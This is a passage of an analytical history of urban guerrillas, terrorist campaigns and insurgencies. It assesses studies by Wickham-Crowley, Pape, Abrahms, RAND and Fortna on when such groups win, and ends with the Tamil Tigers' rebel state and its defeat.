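Gillespie's *A Critique of the Urban Guerrilla* describes young radicals who had lost faith in reform. After these defeats, many of them took up arms in the cities where they already lived. Carlos Marighella, a Brazilian who had broken with the Communist Party, wrote their best-known manual in 1969. He saw urban attacks as preparation for a rural war. He expected the government to respond with searches, mass arrests and torture that would make ordinary life unbearable, and the public to blame the government. The FLN had relied on the same kind of provocation at Philippeville. Brazilian police killed Marighella in November 1969, and his organisation did not survive for long.

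The Tupamaros in Uruguay did better for a while. In the 1960s they robbed banks, published evidence of financial corruption and mostly avoided killing, and many Uruguayans liked them. In 1970 they kidnapped and killed Dan Mitrione, an American police adviser. By then the government was suspending civil liberties and the police were torturing prisoners. This was the repression that Marighella had expected, but it did not lead to an uprising. In the election of November 1971 the left-wing coalition that the Tupamaros favoured won only about 18 percent of the vote.

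In April 1972, after the Tupamaros had killed four people in one day, parliament declared a state of internal war. The army broke the organisation within months. Nearly half of Uruguay's people lived in the capital, and the country had no mountains where the survivors could regroup. The army kept its new powers, joined the president in closing parliament in June 1973, and ruled until 1985. The Tupamaros' strategy had helped bring the army into politics, but they were not solely responsible for the takeover, since the army had already beaten them by then. One former Tupamaro, José Mujica, later governed Uruguay after winning the 2009 presidential election.

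The Red Army Faction (RAF) borrowed the idea of the urban guerrilla for West Germany. Its founders believed the state was still fascist underneath and that attacks would make this obvious. They bombed American bases and German targets in May 1972, and the police arrested most of the leaders within weeks. In 1977 their successors kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' federation, to exchange him for prisoners. The government refused, even after Palestinian allies of the RAF hijacked a Lufthansa airliner, and the RAF murdered Schleyer. The group killed more than thirty people before it dissolved in 1998.

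West Germany did pass harsher laws and screen public employees for radical views. Many liberals objected, but they could sue, publish and vote. Goodwin argues that people seldom join revolutionaries if they can get even some of what they want through safer channels. The police were also fairly good at arresting actual members of the RAF, so a student who disliked the government could stay safe by not joining, whereas staying out of the FLN often didn't protect Algerian villagers after Philippeville.

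### Wickham-Crowley's comparison

In *Guerrillas and Revolution in Latin America* (1992), the Georgetown University sociologist Timothy Wickham-Crowley tried to explain why some guerrillas won and others failed. According to a summary by Chamberlain (2007), he compared Cuba, Venezuela, Guatemala, Colombia, Peru and Bolivia between 1956 and 1970, and Nicaragua, El Salvador, Guatemala, Peru and Colombia between 1970 and 1990. He also included countries where guerrillas were weak or never appeared, which avoids the mistake of studying only winners.

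He coded each case as having or lacking four conditions:

- strong peasant support for the guerrillas
- substantial guerrilla military strength
- a "patrimonial praetorian regime", meaning a dictator who runs the state as private property and the army as a bodyguard
- the loss of American support for the government

The outcome was whether a social revolution followed.

Researchers call the result a truth table. To build one, according to *QCA for Field Research* (2025), the researcher records each case as a combination of conditions plus an outcome, then groups the cases that share a combination. If two combinations differ in only one condition and lead to the same outcome, the researcher can drop that condition because it made no difference there. Wickham-Crowley ended up with one winning combination and three patterns of failure.

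| Pattern | Peasant support | Military strength | Personal dictatorship | American support lost | Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba 1959, Nicaragua 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Popular guerrillas against an elected government or collective military rule | Yes | Either | No | Either | No |
| Weak guerrillas, or none, against a stronger government | No | No | Usually no | Usually no | No |
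| Personal dictator without a strong guerrilla opponent | Weak or none | No | Yes | Either | No |

Nicaragua in 1979 met every condition in the table. The Sandinistas had supporters in the countryside and several thousand armed fighters, the Somoza family had controlled the army for more than forty years, and President Jimmy Carter had cut off military aid. None of the conditions held in Bolivia in 1967. Guevara had about fifty men and no peasant support, Barrientos did not personally control the army, and the United States was training his troops.

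Bolivia lacked every condition, so nobody can tell from it which absence mattered. Cases that lacked only one are therefore more useful. Between 1958 and 1963 Nicaragua had the same ruling family, the Somozas, but only weak guerrillas, and the family stayed in power. El Salvador's guerrillas in the 1980s were strong and had wide rural support, but they faced an army that ruled as an institution, and they did not win. Neither a strong movement nor a fragile dictatorship seems to have been enough alone.

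Few countries had both a personal dictator and a strong guerrilla movement. New Politics lists six other Latin American countries with military dictatorships in the 1950s, and guerrillas overthrew none of those dictatorships in that decade. Haiti, Paraguay and Manuel Noriega's Panama all had personal dictators but no strong guerrilla movement. Most of the movements that did win over peasants were fighting elected governments or armies that ruled collectively. According to the later Wickham-Crowley article, the stronger movements of the 1970s grew through long, patient organising against closed regimes, which hardly resembles Debray's small motor.

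The table's four yes-or-no conditions allow sixteen combinations, but not all of them occurred. In no case did a personal dictator face strong, popular guerrillas and keep American support, so the table can't show whether he would have survived. Wickham-Crowley treats the American withdrawal partly as a result of the other conditions. He argues that a strong guerrilla movement facing a personal dictator forms an alliance with moderates from other classes, whose talk of elections and constitutions makes it awkward for Washington to keep supporting the dictator. Richard Gillespie's review praised Wickham-Crowley's book for correcting writers who had overrated foreign support for either side.

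### Why personal dictatorships broke

Goodwin explains how personal rule weakens a government. A personal dictator mainly fears his own officers, so he makes a coup difficult by promoting them for loyalty, moving them often between posts and giving them overlapping responsibilities. He also hands contracts and jobs to relatives and friends, which turns other businessmen against him.

These habits become dangerous once a serious rebellion starts. An army that rules as an institution can remove an unpopular general and hold an election, which gives moderates an alternative to the rebels. In a personal dictatorship nobody can remove the dictator, so people who want only a change of president end up supporting a revolution. Goodwin also expects a personal dictatorship to fight badly, because its officers hold their posts for reasons other than competence.

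Anastasio Somoza Debayle's government in Nicaragua went through most of these steps. After an earthquake destroyed much of the capital in 1972, he embezzled relief money and his own companies took over the rebuilding. Businessmen complained of "disloyal competition". The murder of the opposition newspaper editor Pedro Joaquín Chamorro in January 1978 turned more of them against him. A coalition of moderates negotiated with Somoza for months, but he refused to leave before his term ended in 1981, and the talks collapsed in January 1979. The moderates then supported a general strike alongside the Sandinistas' final offensive. Some officers of the National Guard, Somoza's army, had considered removing him, but he had 85 guardsmen arrested for plotting.

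Somoza left on 17 July 1979 with his family and the Guard's general staff, and the Guard collapsed without him. The air force defected to Honduras the next day, other officers fled toward the borders, and the Sandinistas entered the capital almost unopposed on the night of 19 July.

In El Salvador, officers overthrew their unpopular president, General Carlos Humberto Romero, in October 1979, three months after Somoza fled. The new junta brought in Christian Democrats and prepared elections, while the army and its death squads murdered more than a thousand people a month in 1980. The reforms were limited, but they kept most of the wealthy and some moderates from siding with the guerrillas. The army grew from about 10,000 men to 56,000. The war killed about 75,000 people and ended in 1992 with a peace agreement under which the guerrillas became a political party. Guatemala's army also survived,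 after replacing its leaders, holding elections and massacring villagers on an even larger scale.

### What American support was worth

The United States stopped arms shipments to Batista in March 1958. His army still had far more weapons than Castro did, so the embargo probably hurt its confidence more than its supplies. That summer roughly 10,000 soldiers attacked a few hundred guerrillas in the mountains and failed. Some units surrendered, and officers began looking for a way out of the war. In December the American ambassador told Batista that Washington no longer supported him, and he left the country on New Year's night. His army put up little further resistance, much as the Afghan army collapsed after the American withdrawal in 2021.

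Somoza lost more materially. The Carter administration wanted to remove him but keep the Guard, which was nearly impossible because the Guard was loyal mainly to him. In June 1979 the Organization of American States rejected an American proposal for a peacekeeping force and voted 17 to 2 to demand his resignation. Somoza later blamed that vote for his fall. Carter also ruled out sending American troops alone. By early July the Guard was short of ammunition, partly because imports had stopped.

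Losing American help hurt both men, but both were already in trouble, and other governments survived the same loss. Guatemala lost most of its official American military aid in 1977, before the worst of its war, and its army still defeated the guerrillas in the field. The Salvadoran army ruled as an institution, but its survival is weaker evidence for Goodwin because it received massive aid and might have lost without it.

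### How much two victories can prove

Wickham-Crowley had only two successful cases, Cuba and Nicaragua, so nearly anything they shared and the failed cases lacked would fit the outcome as well as his four conditions do.

The coding is another weakness, because he already knew who had won when he decided whether peasant support was "strong". This is partly a result of the method. Charles Ragin, who developed it, tells researchers to learn each case thoroughly first, and says that they usually need to return to the cases after seeing preliminary results. This makes for better history, but it also makes it easy to adjust a doubtful entry until the table shows a neat pattern.

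The entries for peasant support in Nicaragua and personal dictatorship in Cuba are both doubtful. Goodwin reproduces a sample of 542 people who died fighting on the Sandinista side, of whom 29 percent were students and only 5 percent were in the category that included peasants. Humberto Ortega, a Sandinista commander, admitted that the guerrillas had expected the masses to support them but had ended up supporting a mass uprising, mostly in the towns. The Sandinistas did have a rural base, but a researcher who didn't know the outcome might have hesitated to call peasant support decisive. Goodwin writes that Batista, the Cuban ruler, fits the type of the personal dictator only "to a lesser extent".

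Calling a government fragile because it fell is circular. In September 1978 the National Guard retook every city the rebels had seized, and Somoza felt secure enough to release 350 political prisoners. Goodwin avoids some of this circularity by relying on who commanded the Guard, which anyone could see long before 1979.

Other explanations fit the same cases. Bye (1982), in *The Success of the Nicaraguan Revolution*, points out that most countries with guerrillas were in deep social and economic crisis, so he looks to the Sandinistas' strategy to explain why they won. The Cuban revolution may also have made it harder for its imitators to succeed. After 1959 Washington trained Latin American armies to fight guerrillas, and landowners and businessmen had seen what happened to their Cuban counterparts. The table treats each country as a separate trial, although every later government could learn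 from Cuba.

Wickham-Crowley also did not code whether other states helped the rebels. The Sandinistas had camps in Costa Rica and Honduras, and between May and July 1979 Costa Rican planes brought 320 tons of weapons from Cuba, though Costa Rica kept half of them. Guerrillas in El Salvador also got weapons from abroad but did not win, so foreign help doesn't obviously separate winners from losers. It may, however, have determined how quickly Somoza fell.

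Cases outside Latin America also support Goodwin's argument about personal dictators. Two on his list, the Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, fell in 1979 and 1986 after mass protests and army defections, without guerrillas conquering either country. But Daniel Ortega, Humberto's brother, later built a family-run government in Nicaragua that survived enormous protests in 2018, because the police and armed loyalists stayed on his side and the protesters had no army.

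## What outcome studies found, 2003–2015

Wickham-Crowley had only two victories to study, but from 2003 several political scientists counted outcomes across larger sets of groups, some numbering in the hundreds. The success rates they reported ranged from zero to about half, mainly because they disagreed about which groups were terrorist and what counted as winning.

### Pape's claim about suicide attacks

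Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, collected 187 suicide attacks worldwide between 1980 and 2001. He argued that religious fanaticism could not explain them, since the most frequent attackers were the Tamil Tigers, who had a Marxist-Leninist ideology. He also found that target states had made significant policy changes in six of eleven campaigns, and he called a success rate of 50 percent remarkable. He concluded that suicide terrorism was spreading largely because terrorists had learned that it works.

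Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, disputed three of the victories Pape had counted for Palestinian groups. Pape recorded Israel's 1994 withdrawal from parts of Gaza and the West Bank as two separate victories, although the number of Israeli settlers was growing quickly at the time. The third was Israel's release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin from prison in 1997. Hamas wanted a Palestinian state in place of Israel, so these were small gains at best. Without them, Pape's success rate falls from six in eleven to three in eleven, or 27 percent.

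Ten of the eleven campaigns were against just three states (Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey), and six of those were against Israel. If Israel was unusually willing to make small concessions in the 1990s, that would have raised the average for all eleven.

Abrahms adds that guerrilla groups, which he defines as those that attack mainly military and diplomatic targets, account for all the victories in Pape's data. This seems true only if one excludes the Palestinian victories, because Abrahms himself classifies Hamas as attacking mainly civilians.

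A deeper problem, which better counting could not fix, is that Pape looked only at campaigns that used suicide attacks. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) showed in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* that such data cannot support his explanation of why groups adopt suicide tactics. The same objection applies to his success rate, because he could not compare it with the rate for rebels who only ambush soldiers.

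### Twenty-eight groups and forty-two objectives

Abrahms's own count covered all 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He compared the groups' 42 stated objectives with the outcomes and rated each objective a total, partial or limited success, or no success.

He set the rules to favour the terrorists. He counted partial successes as successes and credited terrorism with all of them, even where something else, such as a peace process, might have helped. He did not penalise groups for provoking the government into a damaging response. The groups had also had plenty of time to succeed, having been active since 1978 on average.

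Even so, the groups had achieved only 3 of the 42 objectives, or 7 percent. Abrahms contrasts this with economic sanctions, which scholars generally consider a weak tool but which succeeded 34 percent of the time in the leading study. The comparison is a little unfair, because states impose sanctions and states are much stronger than terrorist groups. Abrahms anticipates this objection and replies that blaming a group's weakness concedes his point that such groups seldom change government policy.

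Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, achieved two of the three successes by driving out international peacekeepers in 1984 and Israeli troops in 2000. The Tamil Tigers achieved the third by controlling much of the northern and eastern coast of Sri Lanka from 1990. None of the 28 groups had replaced a government it was fighting.

Abrahms's explanation is target choice. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers, police and diplomats never achieved an objective of any kind, while guerrilla groups achieved all three. Sorting his 42 entries by both target and objective shows how much evidence there is for this:

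| Main target | Territory | Ideology | Other | All objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 0 of 3 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 28 |
| Military | 3 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 14 |

"Territory" here means expelling a foreign army or winning land for a nation. "Ideology" means changing a country's political system or destroying the country, so it includes nearly every attempt to take over a government.

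Groups with ideological objectives failed whether they attacked soldiers or civilians, so only the eight territorial objectives provide much evidence about target choice. Groups that mainly attacked military targets achieved three of their five territorial objectives, while groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their three. If target choice made no difference, all three successes would fall to the first set of groups by chance about 18 percent of the time. Two of the successes also belong to the same group, which further weakens the evidence. These 28 groups don't establish that target choice matters, though Abrahms may well be right that it does.

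The finding that groups attacking civilians never succeed also depends on his counting limited successes as neither successes nor failures. Three of the four limited successes belonged to al-Qaeda, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, all of which attacked mainly civilians. Counting all four as successes raises the overall success rate to 17 percent and the rate for groups that attacked civilians from zero to 3 out of 28.

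Abrahms used the State Department's list to avoid choosing only famous winners. But the list covers groups that were active terrorist organisations in 2001, so it leaves out those that had already won and disbanded or formed governments, such as the FLN. It therefore probably understates how often such groups have succeeded over the long run.

### Why governments refuse

Abrahms bases his theory of why attacks on civilians fail on correspondent inference theory, which the social psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Jones's theory, people tend to infer what someone wants from the consequences of their actions. If a group blows up apartment buildings, the most visible consequences are deaths and public fear. The government and the public conclude that the group wants to destroy their society, even if it has asked only for troops to leave a province. They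 then see no point in conceding, because they expect a concession to lead to further attacks.

He applies this to the September 1999 apartment bombings in Russia, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Palestinian violence in the first intifada, the uprising that began in 1987. In Schelling's terms, the attackers fail to persuade their victims that giving in will end the pain.

The theory is about bargaining. It could explain why the United States ignored bin Laden's demands, but it explains less about rebels who are about to capture the capital, because they no longer need to convince the government of anything.

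In *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited*, Abrahms (2012) repeated the test with 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups. He found that campaigns against civilians were significantly less effective at winning concessions than guerrilla campaigns against military targets. This is better evidence than the 2006 article because having 125 campaigns makes it easier to separate the effect of target choice from other differences between groups. But success still means winning concessions, so a campaign can count as successful without bringing the rebels any closer to governing.

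Studies disagree about whether terrorism wins concessions. An essay in H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic review forum, described the empirical literature as "rather united" in finding that terrorism strengthens hardliners and makes a bargain less likely. But *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas 2014) found that in African civil wars between 1989 and 2010, governments were more likely to negotiate with rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks, and also offered them more concessions.

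These findings may be compatible. A government can invite rebels to talks and offer them some ministries to stop the bombings, while refusing the independence or regime change they are fighting for. Thomas's result would then be about what governments concede to stop attacks, and Abrahms's about whether rebels reach their stated goals.

### How 268 groups ended

In *How Terrorist Groups End*, a RAND Corporation monograph, Jones and Libicki (2008) compiled a list of 648 terrorist groups that had existed at some time between 1968 and 2006 and examined what became of them. They counted 244 as still active and 136 as splintered, meaning that the group had ended but its members had carried on with terrorism elsewhere. The other 268 had ended, and most of their members had given up terrorism.

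Of those 268 groups, 43 percent turned to nonviolent politics, police or intelligence agencies broke up 40 percent, and military force ended 7 percent. The remaining 10 percent achieved their goals, which Jones and Libicki call victory.

About 27 of the 268 groups that ended had won, which is 10 percent of those groups and roughly 4 percent of all 648. As an estimate of a terrorist group's chance of winning, 4 percent may be too low because some of the 244 active groups might still win, and 10 percent is too high because it leaves out the 136 that splintered without winning. Adding the splintered groups to the ones that ended gives 27 out of 404, or just under 7 percent, which is probably the fairest figure. Other studies covering hundreds of groups had similar results. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, they found that 7 to 13 percent of groups achieved some or all of their aims.

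"Victory" in this study means that a group got what it wanted, whether or not terrorism caused it. Several Armenian groups, for example, wanted an independent Armenia and disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, though they had done nothing to bring about the collapse. The RAND monograph concludes that terrorism rarely caused the outcome even when a group got what it wanted, and names the African National Congress in South Africa as one of the main exceptions.

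The 43 percent that turned to politics are hard to classify as winners or losers. They include the FMLN in El Salvador and RENAMO, which won 112 seats in Mozambique's parliament in 1994. They also include Gracchus Babeuf, a French group that carried out a few attacks over the first Gulf War and then stopped.

Nearly two thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, and few of those could realistically have come to run a country. Groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely won, but those with more than 10,000 won over 25 percent of the time. Police were very effective against small groups but almost never ended one with more than 1,000 members.

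Involvement in an insurgency made a similar difference. RAND found that, of the terrorist groups involved in insurgencies that had ended, nearly half settled with the government, 25 percent won, and 19 percent lost to armies. A terrorist group that became an insurgent force therefore had much better prospects than the average terrorist group.

Jones and Libicki measured each group at its largest, so their results don't show that size produces victory. Groups often grow because they are winning, as the FLN's provincial forces did after the ceasefire. Jones and Libicki also point out that a group may be large because it has lasted long enough to recruit many people.

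They also disagree with Abrahms about why a few groups won and most did not. In their data, most of the groups that won had narrow goals, such as a policy change or a piece of territory, and no group that wanted a social revolution or an empire had won since 1968. They take this as evidence that target choice is not the main explanation. Abrahms's own table fits both explanations about equally well.

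No religious group in the data had won by 2006, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Every group in the data had used terrorism, so the data cannot show whether they would have done better without it.

### Fortna's comparison

Fortna designed her study to supply that comparison. The version she published in 2015 covers 104 rebel groups that fought in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. She counted only indiscriminate attacks as terrorism, classed 24 of the groups as users of high-casualty terrorism, and compared them with the other 80.

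By January 2015, none of the 24 rebel groups that used terrorism had won outright. Fortna concluded that such groups were generally less likely to achieve their political aims than rebels who did not use terrorism. Terrorism hurt a group's chances somewhat less against a democracy, but even there no group won by terrorism.

Fortna excluded coups as well as anticolonial wars, and the two exclusions probably push the result in opposite directions. Some victorious anticolonial movements, such as the FLN, had bombed civilians, so leaving them out makes terrorism look less effective. Coup plotters can win in a day without killing any civilians, because they already command soldiers near the capital. Including them would have added easy victories to the comparison group that had nothing to do with avoiding terrorism, so their exclusion makes terrorism look more effective.

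Restricting the study to civil wars also removes most of the small groups on RAND's list. The Red Army Faction could never have fought a civil war against West Germany, and its failure is weak evidence of what terrorism does for an army of several thousand rebels. Fortna's 24 groups had all got much further than the Red Army Faction did.

### Surviving and winning

Fortna also found that wars lasted longer when the rebels used terrorism. She estimated that in any short period, such as a month, an ongoing war was 41 percent as likely to end when the rebels used terrorism as when otherwise similar rebels did not (a hazard ratio of 0.41).

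If an ordinary civil war has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, half of all such wars will be over in under seven years. With a hazard ratio of 0.41, the yearly chance is about 4 percent, and it takes about 16 years for half of the wars to end.

The ratio covers every kind of ending, including the rebels' defeat. Fortna concludes that rebels face a choice between surviving as an organisation and winning. Bombing can keep a small group such as the IRA going for decades, but also drives away civilians who might have helped the group govern.

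Leaders may prefer survival even if their followers would rather win. A commander whose group is likely to lose has a lot to gain from leading it for another ten years, and could face prison or death if it is defeated. This would help explain why groups keep using a method with such a bad record.

Some of the difference in war length could come from how researchers classify groups. If one serious attack at any point in the war makes a group terrorist, a group that fights for 20 years has much more time to carry one out than a group that wins or collapses in its first year. Wars involving terrorist groups would then be longer on average even if terrorism did nothing to prolong them. Researchers can avoid this by counting a group as terrorist only from its first such attack onward.

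### What zero wins in 24 can exclude

Even with no wins in 24 attempts, the true chance of winning could fall within a fairly wide range. If every group has the same chance p of winning and the results are independent, the chance that all 24 fail is (1 − p)²⁴.

| True chance that a group wins | Chance of seeing no wins in 24 |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 62 percent |
| 5 percent | 29 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 percent |
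| 15 percent | 2 percent |
| 25 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 50 percent | about 1 in 17 million |

Statisticians usually reject any success rate that would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. By that standard, zero successes in 24 rules out a rate above about 12 percent, and so anything like Pape's 50 percent, at least for outright victory in a civil war. It is also very unlikely that these groups had the 25 percent chance that RAND found for insurgent groups that had ended, though some of the wars in Fortna's data were still going on in 2015 and could yet produce a winner.

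Zero victories in 24 does not exclude a success rate of 5 or even 10 percent, so it is consistent with RAND's 7 percent and gives no support to the claim that terrorists never win. One victory would raise the rate to 4 percent, so extending the count a few years past January 2015 could noticeably change the result.

Showing that terrorism lowered the chance of victory is harder still, because rebels of every kind usually fail. Suppose 8 of the 80 comparison groups (10 percent) had won. If terrorism made no difference, a random selection of 24 groups from all 104 would still contain none of the eight winners about 11 percent of the time. At least 11 of the 80 would have to win for that chance to fall below 5 percent.

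This calculation uses only outright victories. Fortna's five-step scale also uses the other outcomes, so her conclusion that terrorism hurts rebels rests on more evidence than the absence of victories alone. The calculation also treats the 24 groups as independent, but groups that fought the same government in the same years were not, so the real range of possibilities is somewhat wider.

### Did weak groups choose terrorism?

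People often call terrorism the weapon of the weak. If that is right, groups that use terrorism would lose more often than other groups even if terrorism had no effect on the outcome.

In a hypothetical set of 200 rebel groups, half are strong and half are weak. Strong groups win 20 percent of the time and weak ones 5 percent, whatever tactics they use. If 80 of the weak groups and 20 of the strong ones turn to terrorism, 8 of those 100 groups will win, compared with 17 of the other 100. Terrorism appears to cut the chance of victory by more than half, but the groups that use it win less often only because more of them are weak.

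Comparing groups of similar strength corrects for this, and the difference then disappears. Fortna does so statistically, with controls that include the rebels' military strength relative to the government, national income, how democratic the government was and whether the rebels wanted to secede.

This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it works less well if strength is measured crudely. Measures of rebel strength usually sort armies into a few broad categories, and two groups that both count as "much weaker than the government" can differ enormously in discipline, money and the loyalty of their commanders. If the worse-off group in each category turns to terrorism, some of the bias remains.

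Military strength may also be the wrong thing to measure. Polo and González, in *The Power to Resist*, find it puzzling that rebels use terrorism, since most need some support from local civilians and terrorism risks alienating them. They explain it as a way of mobilising people and try to predict when in a war rebels will use it. If they are right, a group may turn to terrorism because it is short of recruits, which would hurt its chances even without terrorism. Terrorism may also relieve the shortage, as the attack at Philippeville seems to have done.

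Controlling for strength can also bias the result in the other direction. If terrorism weakens a group, for instance by driving away a sponsor, comparing groups of equal strength hides that damage and makes terrorism look less harmful to the group than it is. It is therefore best to measure strength before the first attacks, but for many rebel groups there are no good figures from that early.

Controlling for a group's strength can't fully separate the effect of a tactic from the reasons for choosing it. Fortna's results still make it hard to argue that terrorism is a good route to power in a civil war, but it is much less certain that terrorism makes groups lose wars they could have won.

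### What the winning insurgencies had

Another set of studies examined which insurgencies won. According to *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)* (Aronson, Huth and colleagues, 2015), recent work had argued that civil wars differ greatly from wars between states. Military capability predicts the outcome of wars between states fairly well, whereas many explanations of civil wars stressed politics and economics. The large datasets mostly cover things an outsider can record, such as foreign aid and the army's equipment. They contain much less about rebel courts or what villagers wanted, so they cannot show that mass support and administration mattered less.

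*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki 2010), another RAND study, examined 89 insurgencies. Governments had won 28, insurgents had won 26, 19 had ended with mixed results, and 16 were still going on. Insurgents won almost half of the wars with a clear winner, a far better record than that of terrorist groups in general.

Outside sponsors made a large difference. In the wars with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won about two for every one they lost, while those whose sponsor had withdrawn its help won about one for every four they lost. Insurgents with a sanctuary also did better than those without one.

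Some of the causation probably runs the other way, because states have good reasons to arm rebels who look likely to win and to drop them when they start losing. Wickham-Crowley raised the same problem about the American withdrawal of support from Batista and Somoza. Algeria is a clearer case of shelter helping rebels to power, since the FLN's border army depended on it.

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that governments won about 80 percent of those before the First World War but only about 40 percent of those afterward. They attributed much of the decline to vehicles. A nineteenth-century army on foot bought food from villagers and slept nearby, so its soldiers learned who lived where. A mechanised army carries its own supplies and returns to base in the evening, so it knows less about the people it is policing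 and punishes both rebels and bystanders when it can't tell them apart.

One study's statistical analysis found that more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and governments whose opponents had outside support. The study also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division relied heavily on armoured vehicles, while the 101st Airborne patrolled much more on foot. The 101st was better at gathering information and using force selectively. However, the divisions were in charge of different areas, and the 4th had Saddam Hussein's home region.

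The historical trend has other explanations too. Armies acquired trucks and tanks in the same century that nationalism spread through the colonies, rifles became cheap, and two superpowers armed each other's enemies. Van Wie and Walden (2022), in *Troops or Tanks?*, argue that the focus on equipment neglects how commanders use their soldiers on the ground. Challe's offensive in Algeria illustrates their point, since he got much better results than his predecessors with similar equipment.

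*International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) sorts 147 civil wars between 1944 and 2004 into three types by how the two sides fought. In irregular wars, weak rebels use guerrilla tactics against a much stronger army. In conventional wars, both sides have heavy weapons and front lines. In symmetric nonconventional wars, both sides are poorly armed, as in parts of Africa after governments lost foreign aid.

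Irregular wars dominated during the Cold War, when the superpowers trained and armed guerrillas and the governments they fought. After 1991 the proportion of irregular wars fell sharply. In a 2014 follow-up study, *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas found that governments tended to win irregular wars, which also lasted longest, and that rebels had their best chances in conventional ones.

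This suggests that guerrilla warfare is not a proven way to beat a state. It doesn't follow that guerrillas should switch to conventional war, because rebels can fight one only if they already have territory, heavy weapons and people who can use them. Some rebels capture these, and others have them because they started out as part of the national army.

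## The Tamil Tigers and the Islamic State: rebel states that were destroyed, 1983–2019

By 2004 the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), or Tamil Tigers, had a supreme court, a bank and a navy in northern Sri Lanka. A decade later the Islamic State was taxing and policing millions of people in Iraq and Syria. Both groups bombed civilians and had the territory and heavy weapons that rebels need for conventional war. The Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tigers' state in 2009, and by 2019 the Islamic State had lost all its territory in Iraq and Syria.

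### The Tigers' courts, police and taxes

Velupillai Prabhakaran founded the Tamil Tigers (LTTE) in 1976 to win a separate state for the Tamil minority in the north and east of Sri Lanka. *Governance Practices and Symbolism* (Terpstra and Frerks, 2018) reports that there were more than 30 Tamil militant groups in the early days and that the LTTE eliminated its competitors. In July 1983 the LTTE ambushed and killed 13 soldiers. Mobs in Colombo, the capital, then killed hundreds of Tamils, perhaps as many as 3,000, apparently with help from people in the government. The war that followed lasted 26 years.

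The LTTE governed the Jaffna peninsula from 1990 to 1995. After the army retook Jaffna, the LTTE ruled from the Wanni, a region of forest and farmland further south. Richards, in *An Institutional History of the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE)*, describes a police force of about 3,000 under a former constable, a penal code and a civil code, and courts at every level up to a supreme court. By late 2004 the courts had heard about 23,000 cases, many of them about land and money. The courts were hardly independent, since Prabhakaran decided the appeals. They also assessed the value of land so that the LTTE could charge an annual property tax.

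The Sri Lankan government kept paying teachers and doctors in LTTE territory, and the LTTE taxed their salaries at up to 12 percent. The government indirectly helped fund its enemy, but stopping the salaries would have punished people it still claimed as citizens.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounted to a state. Stokke (2006), in *Emerging State Institutions and Forms of Governance in LTTE-controlled Areas*, saw an emerging state that was authoritarian and preoccupied with security but had some interest in welfare. The economist Muttukrishna Sarvananthan disputed Stokke's facts and methods in *In Pursuit of a Mythical State of Tamil Eelam*. According to *Performing an Insurgent Sovereign Experiment*, critics also thought Stokke had too readily accepted the LTTE's flattering account of itself. The sceptics have a good case on schools and hospitals, which depended on the government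 to pay their staff, but a weaker one on the police and courts, which the LTTE ran alone.

### How the Tigers lost

India armed and trained Tamil militants in the early 1980s, but in 1987 it sent peacekeepers who ended up fighting the LTTE. They left in 1990, and the next year an LTTE suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi, the former Indian prime minister who had sent them. The murder made it harder to bring supplies from Tamil Nadu, the Indian state across the strait, which Richards gives as one reason Prabhakaran expanded his small fleet into a navy, the Sea Tigers. The Sea Tigers grew to between 2,000 and 4,000 members, with attack boats and ocean-going cargo ships. The LTTE could now buy weapons around the world, partly with money from Tamil emigrants, but had to bring them home by sea.

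After a ceasefire in 2002 let LTTE officials travel freely between the north and the east, the northern leadership made the eastern courts, police stations and tax offices report directly to it. This became a cause of conflict with the eastern commander, known as Karuna, who had raised his own taxes and run his region much as he liked. In March 2004 he broke away with between 3,000 and 6,000 fighters. The LTTE had about 25,000 at the time, some 7,000 of them injured or elderly.

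Prabhakaran's forces retook the east within a week of attacking in April, but they no longer trusted recruits from there. After 2006 the LTTE never had more than 4,000 fighters in the east, compared with 7,500 in Karuna's districts before the split. By then Karuna was supplying the Sri Lankan army with intelligence and men.

Prabhakaran also helped bring a more dangerous opponent to power. He told Tamils to boycott the November 2005 presidential election, which hurt the more moderate candidate. The winner, Mahinda Rajapaksa, bought more weapons and set out to destroy the LTTE.

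When full-scale fighting resumed in 2006, the LTTE fought a conventional war that used up ammunition quickly. Between September 2006 and October 2007, the Sri Lankan navy sank eight LTTE supply ships with help from Indian and American intelligence. The LTTE's fixed defensive lines let the army concentrate its artillery, and the army's attacks on several fronts stretched the defenders thin. The army took the east in 2007 and Kilinochchi, the LTTE's administrative capital, on 2 January 2009.

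Sri Lankan officers have said that cutting the sea route "turned the war". The officer Richards cites for this had commanded the navy, so he may have overrated the navy's role. The LTTE would have been in serious trouble after the split even with plenty of ammunition.

The LTTE retreated toward the east coast and forced civilians to go with it, sometimes shooting those who tried to leave. About 300,000 civilians were in its remaining territory in January 2009. Their presence kept up the appearance of a state and made it harder for the army to attack. The LTTE expected the army to keep advancing however many civilians died, and hoped that other countries would then force a ceasefire. The army kept advancing and shelled areas it had declared safe, but no other country stopped it. Prabhakaran died in the last days of the fighting, and Rajapaksa announced victory on 19 May 2009. A United Nations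 panel later said that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died.

### The Islamic State's first attempt, 2006–2010

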